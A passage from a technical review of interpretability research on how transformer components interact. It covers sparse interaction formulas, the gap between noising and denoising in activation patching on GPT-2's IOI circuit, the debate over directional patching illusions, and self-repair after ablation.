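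These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons matter. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because they were easy to interpret. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Whether the same neurons matter from one prompt to the next is a separate question.

### Finding interactions without testing every subset

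Two hundred neurons that are sufficient together could each add a little to the output, or the output could depend on particular combinations of them. Testing every combination of 200 parts is hopeless. The method in *SPEX* gets around this by assuming that only a few Fourier terms are large. It writes the model's output as

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), summed over all subsets T

where S is the set of parts left in place and F(T) is the size of the term for the subset T. Each term is added if an even number of its parts are in place and subtracted if the number is odd. The method finds the large terms in four steps:

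1. It runs the model on 256 masked inputs, chosen so that their results can be sorted into 256 bins. Each bin contains the sum of a different group of Fourier terms. If few terms are large, many bins contain only one large term.
2. It repeats the runs with a fixed group of parts flipped, so that masked parts return and visible parts disappear. A term changes sign if the group contains an odd number of its parts. A term for "never" and "fails", for example, changes sign when "never" is flipped, but not when both words are.
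3. It works out which parts belong to each large term from the pattern of sign changes. An error-correcting code, of the kind used to send messages over noisy channels, determines which groups to flip, so a few wrong signs do no harm.
4. It subtracts the terms it has found from all the bins. This may leave other bins with a single large term, so it repeats the search until it finds no more.

The procedure uses three different sets of bins. For an input of 1,000 to 2,000 words, it takes about 43,000 model runs, which is a lot but far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

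Butler and colleagues reduced the number of runs roughly tenfold with a successor called ProxySPEX. They had noticed that large interactions usually come with large terms for their subsets. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, when a set of parts had one of the largest terms, on average more than 80% of its subsets with one part fewer did too. ProxySPEX therefore masks parts at random and trains gradient boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, to predict the model's output. Trees suit this structure because a tree that splits on "never" and then on "fails" represents the pair and its members together. The trees convert exactly into Fourier terms, and keeping only the largest 200 or so gave nearly the same accuracy. The trees did badly on artificial functions whose large interactions had no subsets with large terms.

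This pattern concerns Fourier terms, so it differs from the effect heredity that OR violates. In a OR b, removing a from the intact model doesn't change the output, but removing it lowers the output by 0.5 when averaged over whether b is present. The pattern therefore doesn't justify ignoring components that have little effect when ablated alone.

### How accurate are the short formulas?

The usual score for these formulas is R², the share of the variation in the model's output that they predict on new random masks. The table compares *SPEX* with the better of two standard additive methods, LIME and Banzhaf values. Sentiment is a classification task on film reviews, HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and DROP questions require steps such as counting or addition. The parts are sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two tasks.

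| Task and input length | R², additive | R², with interactions | Average number of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.58 | 77 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 36 |

Additive formulas miss a lot, especially in short inputs where the model has to combine facts. In the reviews, pairs and triples account for most of what they miss. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, the additive formula scored 0.75, a formula with all pairs scored 0.93, and one with all triples scored 0.98. Larger groups mattered more for the short HotpotQA inputs, where the score rose from 0.38 with the additive formula to 0.63 with pairs, 0.77 with triples and 0.84 with groups of four.

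The case for *few* interactions is weaker. The perfect score on the shortest reviews used more than a third of all possible terms on average, which is hardly sparse. On the longest reviews, 82 terms left 29% of the variation unexplained, which could come from many small interactions. Those reviews also have far more words than terms, so most words have no term of their own, although each might have a small effect. A search for a few large terms doesn't measure how many small ones it missed, and *SPEX* warns that the search can fail if the structure is not sparse.

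The random masks also hide about half the input, so R² mainly measures how well the formula predicts the model's response to badly damaged text. The model may respond differently to ordinary text with one or two words removed.

### Fitting ANDs and ORs

Fourier terms are awkward to interpret because each depends on whether an odd or even number of its inputs are masked. Another line of research uses ANDs and ORs of words. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) selected ten meaningful words from each prompt and ran the model on all 1,024 ways of masking them. They wrote the score of one chosen next token as a sum of AND terms, which count only if all their words are visible, and OR terms, which count if at least one is. In one prompt, having both "strong" and "spatial" visible added 0.87 to the score of "variation".

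AND terms alone can represent any function exactly, by the Möbius transform. Adding OR terms therefore gives infinitely many exact solutions. Lou and colleagues split the output into an AND part and an OR part, and choose the split that minimises the sum of the terms' absolute values, which favours solutions with few large terms. They allow a little noise and keep only the terms above a threshold, which typically leaves 50 to 150 terms per prompt.

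The resulting formulas match the model closely, but that alone is weak evidence, because about 2,000 adjustable terms can match any 1,024 numbers. The small number of terms in the formulas is better evidence. Although the procedure was designed to make that number small, 1,024 unrelated numbers would generally still need about 1,024 terms. But each formula is the sparsest the researchers could find, and it covers only ten selected words, with the rest of the prompt held fixed.

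Lou and colleagues also cite a theorem on when such sparsity should appear. It requires that the network has no interactions above a certain order, that the output rises on average as more words become visible, and that the output doesn't drop too steeply when words are hidden. The theorem thus assumes part of the low-order claim, and researchers have to check by experiment whether a given model meets the conditions.

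Lou and colleagues wrote the 2026 paper mainly to compare models. They took 20 prompts from each of two datasets and paired open models with at most 14 billion parameters, including several from the Qwen and Llama families. They called a term shared if it appeared in both models with the same sign. Each prediction had 2 to 22 shared terms and 58 to 78 unshared ones. Yet among the more advanced models, the shared terms accounted for 61% to 77% of the prediction score.

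These figures are compatible because the percentage is calculated after positive and negative terms have cancelled, and the unshared terms cancel much more than the shared ones. Lou and colleagues interpret the unshared terms as something like noise. That may be premature, because terms that cancel on the full prompt need not cancel when some of its words are missing. The setup also favours agreement, because the researchers chose a next token that both models ranked highly. They also counted single words as first-order interactions, so some of the agreement may simply be about which words matter.

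### From words to attention heads

Even perfect evidence about how words interact would not show how a model's components interact. If a model's answer depends on a single AND of two words, but thousands of neurons each contribute a little to computing it, there is one interaction between words but no small circuit. Conversely, a single neuron that turns on when more than half of twenty words are positive produces many high-order interactions between words.

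In one experiment, Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to model components, specifically the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which answered multiple-choice questions about US history. They tested layers 1 to 3, 14 to 16, and 30 to 32 as separate groups of 96 heads each. For each group, they removed 5,000 random sets of heads and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 questions after each removal. They then used the formula fitted to these results to decide which heads to prune, and tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions.

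Models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than models pruned with an additive formula at all three pruning levels in all three groups. They also beat the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions between heads are therefore large enough to matter in practice. Interactions, particularly between heads in the same layer, accounted for a markedly larger share of the fitted effects in the deeper layers.

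Some of the interaction may come from the experiment's design. After removing heads from a layer, Butler and colleagues scaled up the output of the remaining ones to compensate, doubling it if half of the 32 heads were gone. Removing one head therefore changes what every other head in its layer contributes, which creates interactions within layers even if the heads' original outputs add. The scaling was the same at every depth, so it doesn't by itself explain why interactions grew in deeper layers. Measuring accuracy may also create interactions, because an answer counts as either right or wrong. Two heads can add equal amounts to a logit and still interact in their effect on accuracy if the right answer ranks first only when both are present.

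The experiment also never removed heads from early and late layers together, so it can't detect long-range interactions through the residual stream. It is good evidence that an additive account of heads is incomplete, but it doesn't show how many interactions a complete account would need.

### Layers that work better together

The clearest evidence against adding up single effects comes from a study of how models follow instructions. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) tested whether OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters store a summary of the instruction at its last token, a full stop or a colon. They used eight tasks, such as giving the antonym of an adjective or saying whether an animal can fly.

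To test this, they ran the model once with the instruction and the question, and once with a meaningless filler token in place of the instruction. They then used a form of denoising, copying the residual stream at the last instruction token to the filler token's position, either at one layer or at two layers at once. They measured how far this patching restored the right answer by the answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 if it is the model's top choice, 1/2 if it is second, and so on.

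The best results generally came from particular pairs of layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, layers 3 and 7 were one of the best pairs for the question of whether an animal can fly, but either layer alone achieved much less. For each task, Bigoulaeva and colleagues checked the ten best pairs, example by example, for what they call superadditive effects, where the joint effect is at least as large as the sum of the two single effects. These occurred far more often than chance would explain, with p-values near zero in both model sizes.

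The p-values make this result look more general than it is. The researchers tested only the pairs with the largest joint effects, which are the most likely to be superadditive, and they counted ties as successes. Reciprocal rank also exaggerates joint effects. Suppose each patch alone moves the right answer from 100th to 10th place, and both together move it to first. Each single effect is 0.09 and the joint effect is 0.99, even if each patch adds the same amount to the logit. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues saw the same pattern in the logits, so the choice of measure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

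The two patches also aren't separate components in the usual sense, because they restore the same position at two depths, and the later state already contains much of what was in the earlier one. A plausible explanation is that heads in layers 3 to 6 use the early state to prepare the words of the question, and later heads depend on both those prepared words and the later state. That would be an AND between two stages of processing, which denoising one stage at a time tends to miss.

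Computation graphs can represent this kind of cooperation even though each edge joins only two nodes. A node with two incoming edges can compute an AND of its inputs, and the graph will still show correctly which parts feed into it. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the graphs can't represent it. Cooperation gets missed when researchers score each part separately and discard those that score low.

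## What does activation patching measure when components interact?

Researchers usually read a component's activation patching score as the component's own contribution to the behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the score can also include an interaction between the component and the rest of the model. Noising includes this interaction and denoising leaves it out, so the two methods can identify very different components as important.

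### Four runs of the model

Take one component and one pair of prompts. The component can give its clean or its corrupted output, and the model around it can run on the clean or the corrupted prompt. That makes four possible runs:

| Run | Prompt | Component's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | Y₁₁ |
| Noising | Clean | Corrupted | Y₁₀ |
| Denoising | Corrupted | Clean | Y₀₁ |
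| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | Y₀₀ |

Noising estimates the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising estimates the pure indirect effect (PIE):

NIE = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀

PIE = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀

Subtracting the second from the first gives

NIE − PIE = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

The right-hand side is the mediated interaction (INT) introduced earlier, so NIE = PIE + INT in any network. INT is the extra effect the component has when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one.

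The names vary between papers. Judea Pearl introduced the term "natural indirect effect" in 2001 for the quantity that denoising measures. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention from epidemiology.

The two effects can differ widely, as they do for head 9.9, a name mover in the IOI circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both in GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts, each paired with a prompt that has the same template but three different, newly drawn names. Putting the head's clean output into the corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.575. Putting its corrupted output into the clean run (noising) lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, because the intact model depends much less on this head. INT is therefore 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281. The head ranks first in the model by denoising effect but twelfth by noising effect.

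Researchers often describe such a gap in terms of necessity and sufficiency. For example, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports two attention layers with much larger noising than denoising effects, meaning their INT is positive, and calls them "more necessary than sufficient". The study ranks components by the average of the two scores. If both scores are on the same scale, this average equals PIE + INT/2, so it includes half of the interaction. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the opposite gap, as in an OR gate, for an idealised model with redundant parts.

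### Why every component has a bypass

INT would be zero if the change of prompt could reach the output only through the component, but this never happens in a transformer. The skip connection carries the residual stream around every component, and an attention head also runs in parallel with the other heads in its layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these other routes the component's bypass. When a researcher patches a head in layer 9, the bypass still carries activations from the original prompt, and later layers receive the sum of these and the patched output.

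The four runs also divide up the total effect of changing the prompt:

Y₁₁ − Y₀₀ = PIE + PDE + INT

The pure direct effect (PDE) is Y₁₀ − Y₀₀, the effect of changing the bypass while the component keeps its corrupted output. INT arises only when both the component and the bypass change, so it can't be attributed to either alone. Noising attributes all of it to the component.

The size of INT depends on how the later layers respond to that sum. Let z be the residual stream just after the component has written to it, and let Ψ(z) be the final output measure as a function of z. Switching the component from corrupted to clean moves z by δ_M, and switching the bypass moves it by δ_B. The four runs therefore put z at the corners of a parallelogram. PIE is the change in Ψ along one side, and NIE is the change along the opposite side, after the bypass has moved. They differ only if the slope of Ψ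 in the direction δ_M changes on the way across. Adding up that change gives an exact formula:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here H̄ is the average over the parallelogram of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, which measures its curvature.

The formula can be checked with a single number. Suppose Ψ(z) = z², the corrupted run has z = 0, the component adds 1 and the bypass adds 3. The output is 0 with neither change, 1 with only the component's, 9 with only the bypass's and 16 with both. Denoising gives 1 − 0 = 1 and noising gives 16 − 9 = 7, so INT is 7 − 1 = 6. The formula gives the same value, since the second derivative of z² is 2 everywhere and 1 × 2 × 3 = 6.

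INT is zero if either the component or its bypass stays the same between the prompts, or if their effects on the output are additive. Replacing the average curvature with the maximum gives the upper limit on INT described earlier.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how distance affects INT in six IOI heads by gradually moving each head's patched activation from its clean value to its corrupted value. INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. It was negative for head 9.9 and positive for the S-inhibition head 8.6, so the same pair of prompts can produce interactions of opposite sign for different heads.

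### Similar prompts hide the problem

If INT were small in practice, noising and denoising would rank heads in nearly the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in a single word. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three new names. It was 0.603 for a gender bias task and 0.513 for the Greater-Than task, where the corrupted prompt replaced the last two digits of the starting year with 01. The correlation was lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI with new names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

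These correlations weight every head equally, including the many whose effects are close to zero and whose order hardly matters. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that the important heads change rank, but the individual scores below show that they do in GPT-2 small.

The results also explain why an early study of gender bias in language models could safely assume no interaction. The study changed one pronoun, "she" to "he", and found almost equal noising and denoising effects.

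Using only very similar prompts is not a general solution, though. With swapped names, both IOI prompts contain a repeated name, so patching reveals little about how the model detects the repeat. Ranking heads by noising would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26. With new names, noising ranks one of them, 5.5, second in the model. Its effect of 1.082 consists almost entirely of INT, so a researcher who removes the interaction also misses the head.

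Interactions are mostly absent from transformers compiled with Tracr, which researchers use to check their methods. Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable INT for any component on any pair of inputs in 99 of 129 compiled programs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

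This is because Tracr stores each variable in its own set of perpendicular directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A patched component can interact with its bypass only if some later operation combines its output with another variable that also changed, for instance by comparing two counts. In trained models, variables share directions and nonlinear steps much more freely. A circuit discovery method that scores components one at a time can therefore do well on compiled models without being tested on interactions, the difficulty that matters most in trained ones. Success on such a benchmark is still useful evidence, since a method that fails without interactions is unlikely to work with them.

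### Which heads does each ranking miss?

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit are a useful check on both rankings because Wang and colleagues found them partly by removing groups of heads and did not rely on single scores. The table shows seven of them. Rank 1 is the most helpful head and rank 144 is the most harmful.

| Head | Group | NIE (rank) | PIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.294 (12) | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 |
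| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.473 (142) | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | −0.024 (128) | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.214 (1) | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.082 (2) | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.544 (5) | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 (144) | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 |

The top 26 heads by noising include 19 of the circuit's heads, and the top 26 by denoising include 14. Noising does worst on heads that write the answer. It gives name mover 9.6 the wrong sign, because removing this head from the intact model slightly helps. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect would move 9.6 up to ninth place, but would treat it as harmful to the task. The damage to the backup heads is milder than their fall in rank suggests. Of the four that behave most like name movers, only 9.0 drops out of the top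 26 by noising.

Denoising misses S-inhibition head 8.6 and eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name because the corrupted prompt, a text about Gary, Nora and Naomi, contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Restoring 9.9 helps because its clean output already promotes "Mary". Restoring 8.6 only changes where the name movers attend, and the corrupted prompt has no "Mary" for them to attend to. The missed heads help only when the rest of the clean run is present.

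Three heads are in neither list: the two negative name movers and backup head 11.2. All three lower the right answer's lead under both methods, so any ranking that puts helpful heads first places them at the bottom.

The denoising effect also varies widely across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation is larger than its average. With 1,000 prompts the averages are precise, but for most of these heads they are poor predictors of the effect on any one prompt.

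### Removing whole groups of heads

Scores for single heads also leave out the ablation interaction, xINT, between components that a researcher patches together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who also call it the cross-interaction, measured it for the IOI circuit and the 118 heads outside it, replacing each head's output with its output on the corrupted prompt:

| Ablated heads | Drop in logit difference |
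|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This was true for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd prompts can't explain it. The cross-interaction is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or about −2.5.

The effect of the other heads evidently depends on whether the circuit is intact. Removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help, but raises it by about 1.1 when the circuit is gone, so in that case they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. The usual faithfulness test removes everything outside a circuit and leaves the circuit intact, so its result, 1.44 here, can't be used to infer what the other heads do when the circuit fails.

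Smaller groups show which heads depend on each other. Pairing each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine heads that detect the repeat gives 36 pairs, all with a negative cross-interaction, down to −0.503. Removing one head of a pair reduces the damage from removing the other. This fits a chain in which the S-inhibition heads pass on what the earlier heads detect.

The S-inhibition heads have positive cross-interactions with both negative name movers. Negative name mover 10.7 normally lowers the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 when S-inhibition head 8.6 is removed. Its negative effect therefore depends partly on the same signal that makes the circuit work. With all three name movers removed, 10.7 instead raises the logit difference by 0.27.

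In the Greater-Than task, the first MLP blocks of GPT-2 small form a less simple chain than the original analysis described. In that analysis, each block relies on the ones before it, except that block 2 does not rely on block 1 (counting from zero). In a pure chain, removing an early block also removes part of a later block's input, so pairs should have negative interactions. Block 0 does have negative interactions with each of the next three blocks, but blocks 1 and 2 have an interaction of +0.216. Removing block 1 alone lowers performance by 0.374 and removing block 2 alone lowers it by 0.517, while removing both lowers it by 1.107. Blocks 2 and 3 also have a positive interaction, of +0.134. Block 2 therefore seems to partly duplicate both of its neighbours, and scoring the blocks separately understates their importance as a group.

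### Should researchers remove interactions or study them?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against looking for a better score that isolates a component's own effect. PIE already removes INT, and it misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. They prefer to report INT as a result in its own right, as epidemiologists do with interactions. In one study of stomach infection, drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk for younger people and lower it for older ones, and an average over all ages would have hidden both effects.

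In the IOI circuit, the signs of PIE and INT sort the heads quite well. Name movers and most of the backup heads that resemble them have a positive PIE and a negative INT. Heads that supply information to other heads have a PIE near zero and a positive INT, and negative name movers have a negative PIE and a positive INT. A large INT is also a sign that a score depends heavily on the choice of corrupted prompt.

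Measuring INT for single components takes little compute. For one pair of prompts, noising all 144 heads takes 146 runs, including the clean and corrupted ones, and denoising them too brings the total to 290. But a single INT value combines a head's interactions with everything in its bypass, and different relationships can give it the same sign. Induction head 5.5 and negative name mover 10.7 both have a positive INT, yet their cross-interactions with 8.6 are −0.503 and +0.630. To tell such cases apart, a researcher has to patch pairs of heads, which takes another 10,296 runs for every prompt pair. Patching all triples would take 487,344 more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that measuring INT is "not an escape hatch from combinatorial search", though it may show where to search first.

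The case for interpreting INT also depends heavily on one circuit. Earlier work had already divided the IOI heads into groups with distinct functions, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues could check whether the INT values matched those groups. In a model where many components share several functions, each INT would mix several relationships, and researchers would have no labels to separate them. For now, INT is more useful for showing that a single score is incomplete than for working out what an unfamiliar component does.

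### Patching along a single direction

The patches described so far replace a component's whole output. But if a model stores a concept as a direction in activation space, a researcher may want to patch only that direction. To do this, the researcher measures how much the two runs' activations differ along the direction, then shifts the activation along it by that amount, leaving everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction by training it until patching along it makes the model behave as if the concept had changed.

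Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can succeed without finding anything the model uses. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The signal passes through h₃. The first unit also carries x, but nothing reads it, so it is disconnected. The second unit would affect the output, but it is always zero, so it is dormant. Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

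- Along h₃, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5, as it should be.
- Along h₁ alone, the state becomes (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.
- Along h₂ alone, nothing changes, since h₂ is zero for both inputs.
- Along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The last patch works as well as the first, although it doesn't change h₃, because the difference in the disconnected unit activates the dormant one. This network is linear, so INT is zero for every direction, and the problem can therefore arise without any interaction. It comes from the freedom to treat any direction as a part.

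Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They trained DAS to find the signal that carries the repeated name's position, first or second, to the name movers. One search covered the neurons of the MLP block in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but had seemed unimportant for IOI. The other covered the residual stream after that layer, which has to carry the signal. The first results column shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed on average. A value above 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit.

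| Patch | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP block slightly helped the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. The block has 3,072 neurons and an output of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity can't affect the output. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. They conclude that the patch works mainly by turning on a dormant pathway. They acknowledge that the block might instead contain two signals about the position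 that normally cancel, but they find this implausible because they would then expect such pairs in almost every MLP block between two communicating components.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these patches reveal facts about how the network represents information, and that "illusion" is the wrong word. They first apply the test from the MLP experiment to the small network. They take the h₃ direction, which everyone agrees is genuine, and remove the part that can't affect the output. By their calculation, the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), transfers only 20% of the original change, so a good direction appears to fail the test.

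But that figure depends on the length of the remaining vector. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and this vector has length 0.45. After rescaling to length 1, it transfers the full change from 1 to 5. The same is true of the supposedly illusory direction, because a network with one output reads its hidden units along only one direction. Both directions pass the rescaled test in this example, so it can't support either side. The test is more informative in a real MLP block with hundreds of outputs, where removing the disconnected part can leave very different directions.

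Wu and colleagues' objection to the IOI evidence is stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find anything, since they routinely see much higher rates with DAS. They also point out that the percentage of logit difference removed can be large even when the model's choice never changes. Makelov and colleagues defend that measure by arguing that several components usually carry a signal together, so a part that removes nearly half of the logit difference is important even if it can't change the answer alone. This seems right for IOI, where no single S-inhibition head carries the whole signal.

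Another experiment, on factual recall, trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction fitted to one example may simply learn to produce the desired answer, and that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples. The two sides have since moved closer. Atticus Geiger, who helped write the reply, also co-wrote the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), which says the effect appears strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset.

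Part of the disagreement is still about definitions. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the coordinates of their small network makes the suspicious direction look like the genuine one, and the genuine one look like an odd combination. Preferring h₃ therefore requires a reason to treat the original units as the real parts. In GPT-2 small, the reason is that earlier experiments had identified the S-inhibition heads as the source of the signal. Wu and colleagues would interpret a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure", meaning something the network could do even if it normally doesn't.

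These patches can create unusual internal states. The state (3, 2, 1), for example, never occurs in the small network, whose second unit is always zero. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found similar departures with DAS, sparse autoencoders, and patches along the average difference between two groups of inputs. An unusual state means the effect may come from behaviour the model never shows on ordinary text, though it doesn't by itself make the result wrong.

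### Comparing a direction with the whole state

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) makes the dispute measurable by comparing the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the entire state at the same place, which involves no training. When the changes are small enough for curvature not to matter, the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining directions together change the output in the opposite direction. In the small network above, patching the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the output by +4, patching the direction perpendicular to it in the same plane changes it by −4, and patching h₃ changes it by +4. These effects add up to +4, the effect of patching the whole state.

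How far one direction can exceed the whole depends on an angle θ. It is the angle between the average change in the state and the direction in which the output is most sensitive. If all prompt pairs share that sensitive direction, the largest possible ratio is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle just before the output was 79.7°, which allows a ratio of about 3.3. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS at this point in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. With the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect, the median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model. When they instead trained the direction to match the whole-state effect, its effect was typically within about 3% of that target, so the choice of training objective accounts for most of the excess.

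In six smaller models, ordinary DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 of these, patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when the researchers also patched one other part of the sentence to allow for an interaction. Most of the DAS effects there were small but real changes in the output. Holding later attention patterns fixed removed 75% of their total, so the learned patches worked largely by changing which positions later heads attended to.

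Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state beside the effect of every learned patch, and not treating a place as part of the model's mechanism when only the learned patch has an effect there. By that standard, the MLP direction in GPT-2 small is suspect, because patching it has an effect of 46.7%, while patching the whole block has an effect of −8%. But patching the residual stream direction also has a larger effect than patching its whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), and Makelov and colleagues had checked by other experiments that this direction follows the known IOI circuit. A larger effect therefore doesn't prove that a direction is false. The check would also pass the suspicious direction in the small network, which has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

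## Why does removing an important component often do little damage?

Removing an important component often does little damage because other components offset part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In the IOI circuit, three name mover heads write the right name to the output. When Gong and colleagues set the outputs of all three to zero in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference fell by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight backup name movers as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the eleven separate effects added together, which is the positive interaction mentioned earlier. Single ablations therefore understate the importance of every component involved, as they do for the inputs to an OR gate.

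Gong and colleagues also added up how much each group of heads directly favours the right name over the wrong one:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups supply only about half of the compensation. The rest comes from other heads, including the two negative name movers. Dormant heads taking over can therefore explain at most part of why the damage is small.

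### From one circuit to ordinary text

Wang and colleagues noticed the backup heads in 2022, but only on one narrow task. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". It compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let the later layers respond.

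For most layers and prompts, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The name exaggerates a little, since ablation still lowered the logit on average.

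The attention layers other than the one that took over hardly changed their direct effects, so the response was concentrated in few places. Late MLP blocks had been lowering the top answer's logit, and many of them also responded to the ablation by lowering it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and would have been an obvious explanation for the backups.

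Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads, and from selected prompts to the ordinary text on which models train. For each head they measured

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

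Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, mainly in later layers. It was usually incomplete, and it varied enormously from one token to the next. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the original loss, so the model did better without the head. Circuit discovery can usually still identify the most important heads when repair is incomplete, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and stand out even when their effect is greatly underestimated. The underestimate can, however, change whether borderline heads are included. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, and there are at least four candidate mechanisms.

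### Other heads change what they attend to

In the IOI circuit, two kinds of heads compensate when the name movers are removed. Negative name movers attend to a name that the model is already about to predict and suppress it. Without the name movers, the right name is less prominent, so the negative heads attend to it less and suppress it less. The name movers' output normally makes the backup heads attend less to the right name, so without that output they attend to it more and raise its logit.

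*Copy Suppression* (2023) measured how the direct effects of all heads after the name movers changed, and attributed 39% of the change to the two negative heads. A large part of the repair in this circuit therefore comes from the negative heads suppressing the correct answer less.

If nothing in training removes a model's name movers, the existence of backups needs another explanation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same task, and that each head's activity depends on whether the task still needs doing. The first head to do it also produces a signal that the task is done, which reduces the activity of later heads. On this view, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis, self-repair is a side effect of how the model normally avoids doing the same task twice.

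Some evidence supports this. The backup heads copy names on other kinds of text, and they start doing so on IOI prompts when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. In GPT-2 medium, Rushing and Nanda added three times one head's output to that head's input, which reduced the head's direct effect. But the hypothesis can't cover every head, because Rushing and Nanda saw no obvious self-repair for previous-token and induction heads, which perform more basic operations.

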